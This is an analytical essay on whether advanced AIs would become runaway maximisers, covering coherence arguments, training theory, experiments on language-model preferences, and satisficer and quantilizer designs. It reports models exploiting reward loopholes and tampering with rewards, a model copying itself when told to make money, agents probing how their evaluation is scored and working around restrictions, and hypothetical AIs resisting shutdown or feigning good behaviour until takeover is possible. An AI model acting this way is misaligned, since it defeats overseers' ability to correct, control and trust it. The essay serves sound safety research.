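Thornley objects that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains no claim about such strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

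Completeness is the condition Thornley thinks an AI could do without. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a pound to the egg would make them prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so they have what he calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent the preferences of an agent with even one such gap.

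An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be money-pumped. The agent starts with the egg and a pound. Someone offers the album for both, and since it prefers neither side of the trade, it may accept. The same person then offers the egg without the pound in return for the album. The agent may accept again, and if it does, it ends up with the egg it started with and one pound less.

But its preferences never required the second swap. Thornley proposes that the agent never take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent has given up the egg and the pound together, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

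The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided the agent knows which offers are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down *A* to reach a choice between *B* and *C*. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out *B* as worse than *A* and leaving *C*, which the agent liked less than *B*. But then, by transitivity, *C* would also be worse than *A*, and an agent that planned ahead would have taken *A*.

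Commenters found a flaw in the policy's original wording. Suppose the agent turns down a safe prize for a better gamble, and the gamble goes badly. Someone then offers it a slightly worse version of the safe prize, which is still much better than what it now has. Refusing would be silly, so Thornley agreed that the policy should apply only while the agent has learnt nothing new about how its gambles turned out.

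Shah answered with a small theorem of his own. If an agent has a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps that ends where it began can extract money from it, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepts the theorem but not that it supplies what was missing, and Shah notes that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences.

Another commenter argued that an agent that stuck to its past choices would eventually appear to have complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of decisions, but said it could take a very long time or never happen.

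A more serious reply is *Why Not Subagents* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Wentworth had defended incomplete preferences four years earlier, but Soares persuaded him that he was wrong. In the post's example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any swap of toppings. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

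Suppose that on half of all evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. One or the other vetoes each swap, so they eat mushroom and anchovy equally often. If they signed a contract to accept both swaps, they would eat anchovy and pepperoni equally often, which is better for both. The contract amounts to a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. When the two kinds of offer aren't equally common, they can balance the exchange by letting chance decide which vetoes to give up.

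The post concludes that agents with such gaps tend to fill them. Thornley's policy doesn't answer this argument, since an agent could follow the policy and still refuse every swap. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the contract may fail if John and David expect different offers, and that their argument isn't fully rigorous. An agent also gains only by filling gaps that affect how it responds to future offers, so an AI has little reason to work out whether it prefers eggs to albums if nobody will ever offer it either one.

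### How much is consistency worth?

Bales asks whether a capable AI would bother to make itself unexploitable. Company boards face fierce competition, yet most decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, if Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then each plan loses to another by two votes to one. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because hardly anyone is in a position to exploit these circular preferences.

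Someone could money-pump an AI only if they knew about its inconsistent preferences and had the right things to trade. Most real exploitation relies on lies, threats or better information, which work just as well on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences.

Consistency also takes effort that could go into something more useful. An AI with circular preferences might even have reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then use resources to replace C with A, which makes things worse by the first AI's standard.

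Carlsmith adds that the size of the loss matters. He suggests that people who want to get ahead would gain more from going to the gym or taking a class in public speaking than from making themselves immune to money pumps. An AI that lost £3 a year to circular trades would be under little pressure to change.

In practice, an agent also lacks the computing power to be fully consistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. An agent with 20 possible actions at each of 50 steps has about 10⁶⁵ courses of action to compare. This limit offers only limited reassurance, because an agent can be very capable without comparing every option. The chess engine Stockfish can't compare every line of play, yet it beats the best human players.

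Bales concludes that pressure for competence will push AIs to behave more like maximisers, especially where someone is likely to exploit them, but won't make them maximisers in every situation. That seems a fair assessment of the coherence arguments. They give good reason to expect that an advanced AI won't carelessly waste whatever it cares about, but no reason to expect that it will care how many paperclips there are in other galaxies.

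### Training for a goal and acquiring one

A more direct reason to expect maximisers is that engineers train AIs to maximise things. It seems natural to say that a system trained by reinforcement learning wants reward.

Alex Turner, who led the work on counting goals, argued against this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. On Turner's account, reward shapes a network because the training algorithm makes whatever the system did to earn it more likely. Suppose a robot earns a point each time it puts a can in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led it to do so, which might be an attraction to bins, a dislike of litter or a habit of copying its trainer. It might also be a desire for points, but it doesn't have to be. Training also doesn't reinforce tampering with the points counter if the robot never does so during training.

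This weakens the argument that an advanced reinforcement learner would seize its own reward, but doesn't refute it. A system clever enough to work out how its trainers score it could still come to aim at the score, particularly if that got it a higher score than aiming at tidiness did.

Maier, Maier and David make a broader case in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). They name the belief that training produces a model which really satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and argue that it is almost certainly false for every real system. The gap between the trained model and the best possible one is the sum of three errors:

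gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Suppose a perfect program would mislabel 1 per cent of all photographs of insects. The best network of a given size might mislabel 2 per cent because it is too small to represent the perfect program, which adds one percentage point of approximation error. The network that best fits the photographs the engineers have might mislabel 5 per cent of all insect photographs, which adds three points of estimation error. If training stops before it finds that network and produces one that mislabels 6 per cent, that adds one point of optimisation error. The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero.

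Maier and colleagues regard estimation error as the most consequential kind of error, because a finite set of examples changes the objective. If most of the insects in the training photographs sit on leaves, a network may learn to rely on the leaves and fail when an insect appears elsewhere. Many more rules fit the examples than are right everywhere, as with Yudkowsky's smiles. They therefore argue that developers can't tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, and that systems with general abilities will eventually escape control unless people limit how far they optimise them.

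The first half of this is hard to dispute, but the second half needs another step. A network that confuses leaves with insects isn't pursuing leaves. For its error to become a catastrophe, the trained system must search for ways to bring about whatever it has learnt to favour. The gap between objective and result is therefore evidence that an AI's goal will differ from the intended one, but it doesn't show whether the AI will maximise anything. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory able to predict an AI's effective utility function from how people trained it would be an important advance. Without such a theory, both sides are extrapolating from existing systems.

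### Motives about actions

The maximiser in the paperclip story cares only about results. Carlsmith, in an essay reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that safe AIs would rely instead on motives that concern the action itself. Someone with a firm rule against lying, for example, asks whether what they are about to say is a lie. They don't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number they will tell in their lifetime, so they would refuse to lie today even if that led them to tell five lies next week.

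Carlsmith wants AIs to treat instructions similarly. An AI instructed to let people switch it off should do so, whereas one that maximised its total obedience over time would resist so that it could keep obeying. The first AI could still pursue long-term results, such as earning money for a client over ten years, but only because its instructions required it.

Carlsmith argues that this need not make the AI incoherent. If we insist on a utility function, we can say that today the AI cares a great deal about not lying today, and tomorrow it will care about not lying tomorrow. Its preferences are consistent at each moment, and although the function changes from day to day, the theorems don't cover changes over time.

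Motives of this kind may also tolerate error better. Suppose an AI has learnt "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some strange cases. Carlsmith compares its task to recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs, which image classifiers do fairly reliably even though some tricks fool them that wouldn't fool a person. Finding the most cat-like image possible is much harder to get right. A rule against lying is a filter that an action either passes or fails, so the AI doesn't search for the action that scores highest on it. This avoids Soares's worry about the maximally face-like image, as long as nothing else in the AI is searching for gaps in the filter.

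Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results tenaciously, and any rule will then get in the way of those results. The AI may find a plan that is just as bad but breaks no rule, or it may give the rule too little weight. Suppose an AI counts telling a lie as a loss of 100 points. It won't lie to gain 50 points, but it will lie to take over a country if that is worth 10,000. The more the AI could gain, the more weight the rule needs. Giving the rule infinite weight doesn't work well either, because the AI then couldn't send an email with even a one in a billion chance of misleading somebody. Carlsmith guesses that the weight should be finite, high enough to outweigh the temptations the AI will actually meet and low enough to leave it useful.

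He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, mainly for AIs of intermediate ability with few ways to take control. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on it in AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

### Goals that depend on the situation

An AI's wants might also vary with its circumstances. A language model can act as a careful programmer in one conversation and a murderous pirate in the next. We could describe it with a utility function that takes both an outcome and a context as inputs, so that the same outcome can get different scores in different conversations.

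In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it with no concern for anything but results. He says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. In his account, models pick up a range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", during their first stage of training, on a huge amount of human writing. Later training mostly selects among these instead of installing a new goal. It can also teach a model how to go about a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone, which could lead it to seize power.

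Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, but one commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* rejects that charge. Yudkowsky has denied that the number of goals matters, since he thinks a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would be exactly as deadly as one that wanted only paperclips. This is a good answer to the claim that models have many goals, but it doesn't address the claim that their goals change. An AI that plotted against people in one conversation and had no interest in the plot in the next would struggle to carry it out.

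However, changeable goals may not stay changeable. Suppose an AI wants paperclips half the time and poems the other half, and can rewrite itself. While it wants paperclips, it can expect to make about twice as many if it ensures it never wants poems again. An AI whose goals never extended beyond the current conversation would have no reason to do this. But if even one context gave it a lasting goal and the means to act on it, that could be enough to make the goal permanent.

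Even rare contexts are likely to occur over enough conversations. If one conversation in a million produced such an ambition, three million conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Carlsmith answers that if nearly all copies of a model still followed instructions, people could use them against the few that didn't. That is reassuring if the ambitious copy can't do anything irreversible before the others find it.

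Amodei thinks catastrophe is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, but he accepts what he regards as a more moderate version of the worry. Models behave strangely for many reasons. Some of this behaviour will be focused and persistent, more so as models learn to complete longer tasks, and some will be destructive, so an AI could kill people without maximising anything. It might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game which it wins by eliminating everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than anything the scheming is meant to achieve.

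Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an AI with many strange drives would be any safer than one with a single goal. In a passage from their book that Carlsmith quotes, they argue that a messy mixture of preferences probably includes at least one that can never be satisfied.

Carlsmith has two objections. First, the argument assumes that the AI has many different drives, but some of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI fixed on one thing, such as its reward. Second, even if one drive gives the AI a reason to take over, its inhibitions and its fear of failure may outweigh that reason, unless taking over is "free". A superintelligence that could seize control easily would therefore be about as dangerous with many drives as with a single goal. If an AI had to risk failure, its other drives could determine whether it tried to take over.

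## What do tests of AI systems show about runaway maximising?

Researchers have begun to test whether existing language models behave like maximisers. They cannot give a model the means to convert everything to one value, so they look for smaller signs, such as a model that cheats to raise its score or lets one quantity grow without limit.

### Chasing the score

Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of runaway maximising, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues compared language models trained directly by reinforcement learning to get results, including OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human judgements of their answers. They expected the first group to pursue instrumental goals more often, and built a set of tasks called InstrumentalEval to test this. In one early case, a model told to make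 money began copying itself.

Omohundro predicted this kind of step. But the two groups differ in more than their training method, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. Language models are also trained on many stories about machines that copy themselves, which may explain some of the behaviour.

Training a model and watching what it learns is a more direct test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a loophole that nobody told the models about. In one, the model evaluates its own work, and in another it can tamper with its reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes. The results fit Turner's account of how reward shapes a network. They show that reinforcement learning can give a model a habit of raising its score, but a model with that habit might not try to acquire unlimited resources.

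### When one quantity runs away

Living things need to keep many quantities, such as blood sugar, within limits. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could manage this kind of balance over long runs. They gave each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four tests, with ten runs of each test and 100 steps per run.

Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target. They did much worse with two independent quantities, A and B, that random changes pushed up and down. At each step the model received the current figures and its reward, then chose how much of each quantity to add. The reward fell if either quantity moved too far above or below its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini had already let B climb far above its target when it began to add more and more.

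| Step | Amount of B added | Distance of B above its target |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
| 33 | 25 | 354 |
| 97 | 315 | 10,342 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

A was within 10 of its target at all of these steps. In another run, the same model kept both quantities under control for about 40 steps before B ran away.

In a further test, models divided ten units per step between two goods with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, then moved to 6 and 4, 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and from step 11 put everything into the first good. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. If each good were worth the logarithm of its total, one more unit of the second good would then have added seven times as much value as one more unit of the first. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o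 mini still went from 5 and 5 to 0 and 10 within six steps.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser. The failures do resemble one, but a maximiser of the reward would have stopped adding B at once, because every extra unit made its score worse. One of their hypotheses, that a model starts to imitate its recent actions, explains the first run more simply, since a system trained to predict text is very good at continuing 15, 20, 25. Another hypothesis is that models fall back on unlimited maximisation when confused, because reinforcement learning treats more reward as better by default. This may still be partly right, because imitation doesn't explain why the sequence began or why it went up.

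*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports results from two small models released in 2024 and prints selected runs without failure rates. We can't assume that the models of late 2026, which complete far longer tasks, would fail in the same way or as often. The paper's reason for selecting runs is that averages hide this kind of failure. If one run ended with 1,076 of A and 154 of B and the next with the reverse, the average would be a balanced 615 of each.

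Pihlakas and colleagues also point to Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong in ways that look even less like maximising, sometimes ending in "meltdown" loops from which the model rarely recovered.

### Do models have utility functions?

A maximiser needs a consistent ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models for such a ranking, using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They had each model choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B", then repeated the question with the order reversed.

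They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

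The fit improved as models grew. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, well short of the 100 per cent expected of a maximiser.

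When the researchers varied the quantity of a good, a logarithmic curve often fitted the models' utilities very well. A curve of this shape led the AI in the earlier arithmetic to share its resources instead of giving everything to one side. This is encouraging on the question of total conversion, but the models were choosing between sentences, and the same curve might not hold for quantities of stars.

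The study became best known for its exchange rates between human lives. By its calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics attribute at least part of this to forcing the models to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint meant valuing lives equally, with a four-point scale that had no midpoint. A ranking of countries appeared when the midpoint was missing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48 to 100 per cent of the time.

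Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers addresses some of this criticism, because a model that always picks "A" is then scored as indifferent. But averaging can't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, so the completeness found this way is partly a product of the method. A comment under *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* also quotes Mazeika as saying that letting models reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

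Barnett hopes that a model could supply the utility function people can't write down, but a related problem is that a model's judgements about people's preferences may not be consistent. To be consistent, a model that judges someone would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another should also judge that they would pay £10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested judgements of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

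### Consistent up close?

A stricter test varies one outcome by degrees. An agent that would rather save a small forest than receive a boat should also prefer saving a large forest to receiving the boat. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned 100 outcomes from "Utility Engineering" into ladders, each with seven versions from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and alternative, a model passed if moving up the ladder never made it less likely to choose the ladder's outcome.

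The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80 per cent with reasoning switched on. Across the three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning improved the pass rate more than size did.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25% | 58% |
| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard | 41% | 59% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They are right that fitting a utility function is a weak test, but their own test is very strict, because one small reversal anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8 per cent chance of a reversal, only about 61 per cent of the comparisons would pass. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. The two studies are compatible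 because three outcomes picked at random are usually far apart in value and easy to rank, while neighbouring versions on a ladder are close together.

Neither study made the models act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start work on whichever they picked. Circular preferences were again rarer in more capable models. The models' preferences did not look like those of an agent trying to produce as much as possible. When offered a short or a double-length version of the same job, models picked the short one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. This gap was wider in more capable models. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

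*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which uses choices between investments, likewise finds broad support for treating models as agents with stable preferences. So the more capable models seem to have fairly stable rankings, but a maximiser must also act on its ranking.

### Rankings that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that second half. They worked out how seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

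A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to make an effort produced the better entry 77 per cent of the time, so they could have done better work. What winning would fund did affect their work in some cases, because when it was something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written for no stated outcome.

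This is the most direct evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a goal. A maximiser that believed the offer would have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked highest. The models may not have believed it, and writing one essay gives them little scope to pursue anything. But the result is a good reason not to infer from a model's consistent answers that it is trying to bring anything about.

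### Steady error or scattered error?

If an advanced AI goes wrong, it might pursue a wrong goal steadily or simply behave erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more likely by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. The researchers call the share of this error due to variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

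The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic, although about as accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer. In larger Qwen3 models, variance accounted for a smaller share of errors on easy questions and a somewhat larger share on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

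Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

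Their measure of incoherence is easy to misread because it is a ratio of variance to total error. A model with a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2 scores 20 per cent, while a better model with 1 of each scores 50 per cent, although its answers are less scattered. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper switches between the technical and everyday senses of incoherence, and that its conclusions about future alignment don't follow from the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the paper treats failures with different causes and remedies as one.

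A simpler problem is that the experiments were unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. The tasks had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for them weren't seriously wrong. A student who makes scattered mistakes in a physics exam may still have a steady ambition to get rich. The researchers acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as models improve where the objective is badly specified, which is the case that matters most for a maximiser.

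Models can also be inconsistent in different ways. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probability judgements were consistent with one another. For example, if a model gives a 40 per cent chance of a storm, and a 90 per cent chance that a flight will be late in a storm and 10 per cent otherwise, it should give a 42 per cent overall chance of a late flight. Persistent errors of this kind were unrelated to how long the models reasoned.

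### The Riemann hypothesis without a takeover

The example of an AI that seizes the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis without any such seizure. That does not necessarily make Minsky's example a failed prediction.

The absence of a takeover is weak evidence against runaway maximising, because an AI that couldn't have seized the Earth would have left it alone whatever its goal. Suppose we had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the system was a maximiser of the kind Minsky imagined. If such a system had only a 1 per cent chance of being able to take over, seeing no takeover should lower our estimate from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. If it would almost certainly have been able to take over, the same observation would nearly rule out that it was such a maximiser. The proof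 does refute the view that solving a problem this hard requires unlimited resources or an unlimited drive to acquire them.

The proof does not support Minsky's worry either. It shows that AI systems have become very good at mathematics, which tells us little about what they would do with power. Even if a system used an enormous amount of computing, that would not be evidence that it seeks resources if people had provided the computing.

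Two reports about misbehaviour are more informative. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that OpenAI's agents in a July incident seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. Anthropic (October 2026) found that, in most of the cases it examined, models that took unintended actions had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This kind of persistence is closer to what Minsky had in mind than anything in the proof, but the systems were still pursuing tasks somebody had set.

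### Humanlike and still dangerous

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who supervised the work on revealed preferences, had already argued in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) that today's systems don't fit the classic argument. That argument treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, but language models learn by imitating people, so their goals should be roughly human. The classic argument also led people to expect that better reasoning would bring more maximising. Models have become excellent reasoners, yet it is hard to imagine one consuming the world to keep recounting a user's paperclips.

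They see two remaining dangers. Developers now train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, much as they trained the board-game program AlphaZero, which won with strategies no person would have chosen. The more this training shapes a model, and the less imitation does, the further the model's goals could drift from human ones. The results on loopholes suggest this concern was well founded.

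The other danger would remain even if AIs stayed humanlike, since people rob one another and fight wars over scarce resources. Salib and Goldstein expect people and AIs to compete in the same way, each choosing between cooperation and violence based on what it expects from the other. They propose giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that these AIs gain more from peace. Like any offer of a share of the future, this would do little to restrain an AI that could take over without risk, so the proposal suits AIs of roughly human strength better than a superintelligence.

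### From these models to much stronger ones

None of these tests gave a model a realistic chance of near-total control, the situation for which Tarsney's version of instrumental convergence makes its clearest prediction. A model that does not seek power may have no interest in it or no way to get it. Researchers could stage a convincing opportunity, but a much stronger system would be better at recognising that it was staged, and an AI waiting for a real opportunity would behave well until one came.

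Tests can also miss rare failures. A few thousand successful trials are useful evidence about a customer service system, but they are not enough to show that a system is safe if it will run millions of times, in situations unlike the trials, and a single failure would be irreversible.

The failure of current models to maximise also isn't a fixed fact about language models, because developers can change it through training. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes frontier models as imperfect but fairly coherent in their decisions, and trains small models to state a belief and then choose the action with the highest expected utility given that belief. Developers have practical reasons to do this, since models that decide this way would be useful in business and medicine.

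The tests are more useful for following a trend than for ruling out a catastrophe. Researchers could repeat the two-quantity test on successive models from one family, each trained with more reinforcement learning, and interrupt the runs that go wrong. A model that is only counting upwards should stop when told to. If later models protected the growing quantity from interference, that would be much stronger evidence of a runaway maximiser than B reaching 10,984.

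## Can an AI be made to stop short of the maximum?

If tests can't rule out that later models will maximise, developers could try to build AIs that stop short of the maximum. Some proposed designs change the AI's goals, while others limit how it chooses or how far developers train it. The type of design affects whether the restraint would last.

### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level and doesn't look for a better one. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an AI that gets one point for each paperclip and is satisfied with an expected score of nine. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, it has reached its target and has no reason to make more or to keep recounting them.

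Armstrong objects that the AI could also reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it can expect at least as many as a satisficer would get. If the satisficer has a complicated plan for making nine paperclips, it could rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the maximiser to carry out the plan. An AI that can edit its own code may find this easier than carrying out the plan as a satisficer.

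A comment under the post describes a case where a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will turn down the nine to get ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

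Such cases are unusual. The problem is that a satisficer that can reach its target either way has no preference about whether it becomes a maximiser. An AI that has to make one paperclip could press a button, or it could convert a galaxy and then press the button. Both plans reach the target, and nothing in the design favours the smaller one.

Another comment suggests capping the number of paperclips that count, instead of the expected score. Armstrong's satisficer would accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because that is ten on average. An AI that valued no paperclips after the ninth would find this gamble almost worthless. It would also have a reason not to hand its work to an unlimited maximiser, which might take the gamble. But it would be a maximiser with a bounded goal, and it could still use up resources making sure it had nine paperclips.

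### Picking at random from the best

A quantilizer also doesn't always take the best action, but it has a rule for choosing one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The design, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution, such as a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. The AI ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random according to the weights.

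Keeping only the top hundredth makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before. In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, so

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

If *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it would be for a person. So if a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer will cause one at most one time in ten thousand. The designers don't have to know which actions are dangerous. No other method with the same limit gives a higher expected utility, because the best plan is to raise the top-ranked actions to the limit until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

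This also partly answers Armstrong. If people would hand a decision over to a maximiser one time in a million, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in ten thousand, however well the maximiser would score. This is less reassuring if the people in the base distribution are AI engineers, who may hand decisions to maximisers more often. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep choosing this way when it improves itself or builds new agents.

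The guarantee covers one decision. The table gives the highest possible chance of at least one disaster when the decisions are independent and each has a base risk of one in a million.

| | One decision | 100 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| *q* = 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| *q* = 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A quantilizer can increase the risk much more when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose a takeover requires four steps and a person would take each one time in a hundred, completing the takeover one time in 100 million. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 can make each step up to 100 times as likely, so it could take all four with certainty.

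Designers could apply the rule to whole plans instead, so that the takeover would happen at most one time in a million. But the AI would have to spread its factor of 100 over the whole plan. If the plan had 100 decisions, the AI could make its chosen action only about 5 per cent more likely at each one, so it would do little better than the people whose behaviour it started from. The number of possible plans also grows too fast with the number of decisions for the AI to rank them all.

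The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people would cause the disaster one time in a hundred, a hundredfold limit allows the AI to cause it every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also disappears if the score can underrate actions without limit. Suppose half of people's actions are secretly 1,000 points better than they look and the other half 1,000 points worse. These differences cancel out on average, but the top-scoring hundredth of actions could come entirely from the worse half. If the hidden differences are only ever harms, good actions can't offset bad ones in the average.

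Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise them leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers outperformed the maximisers in all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, in the hopping task with *q* at 0.01, did much better than plain imitation of people. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments are old and small, but they illustrate how easily the gain over imitation can vanish in practice.

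### Staying close to people

Developers of language models already use a related safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. This is a weaker restriction than a quantilizer's because it applies to the average change in behaviour, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 has a divergence of about 4.6 from its base. An AI limited only to that divergence could take a one-in-a-million action 38 per cent of the time, as long as it otherwise behaved as before.

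Any finite KL limit guarantees that an AI will never do something the trusted people would never do, because doing it even occasionally would make the AI's divergence from them infinite. But developers don't have the people's true probabilities, only a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the guarantee doesn't hold when the limit is measured against such a model.

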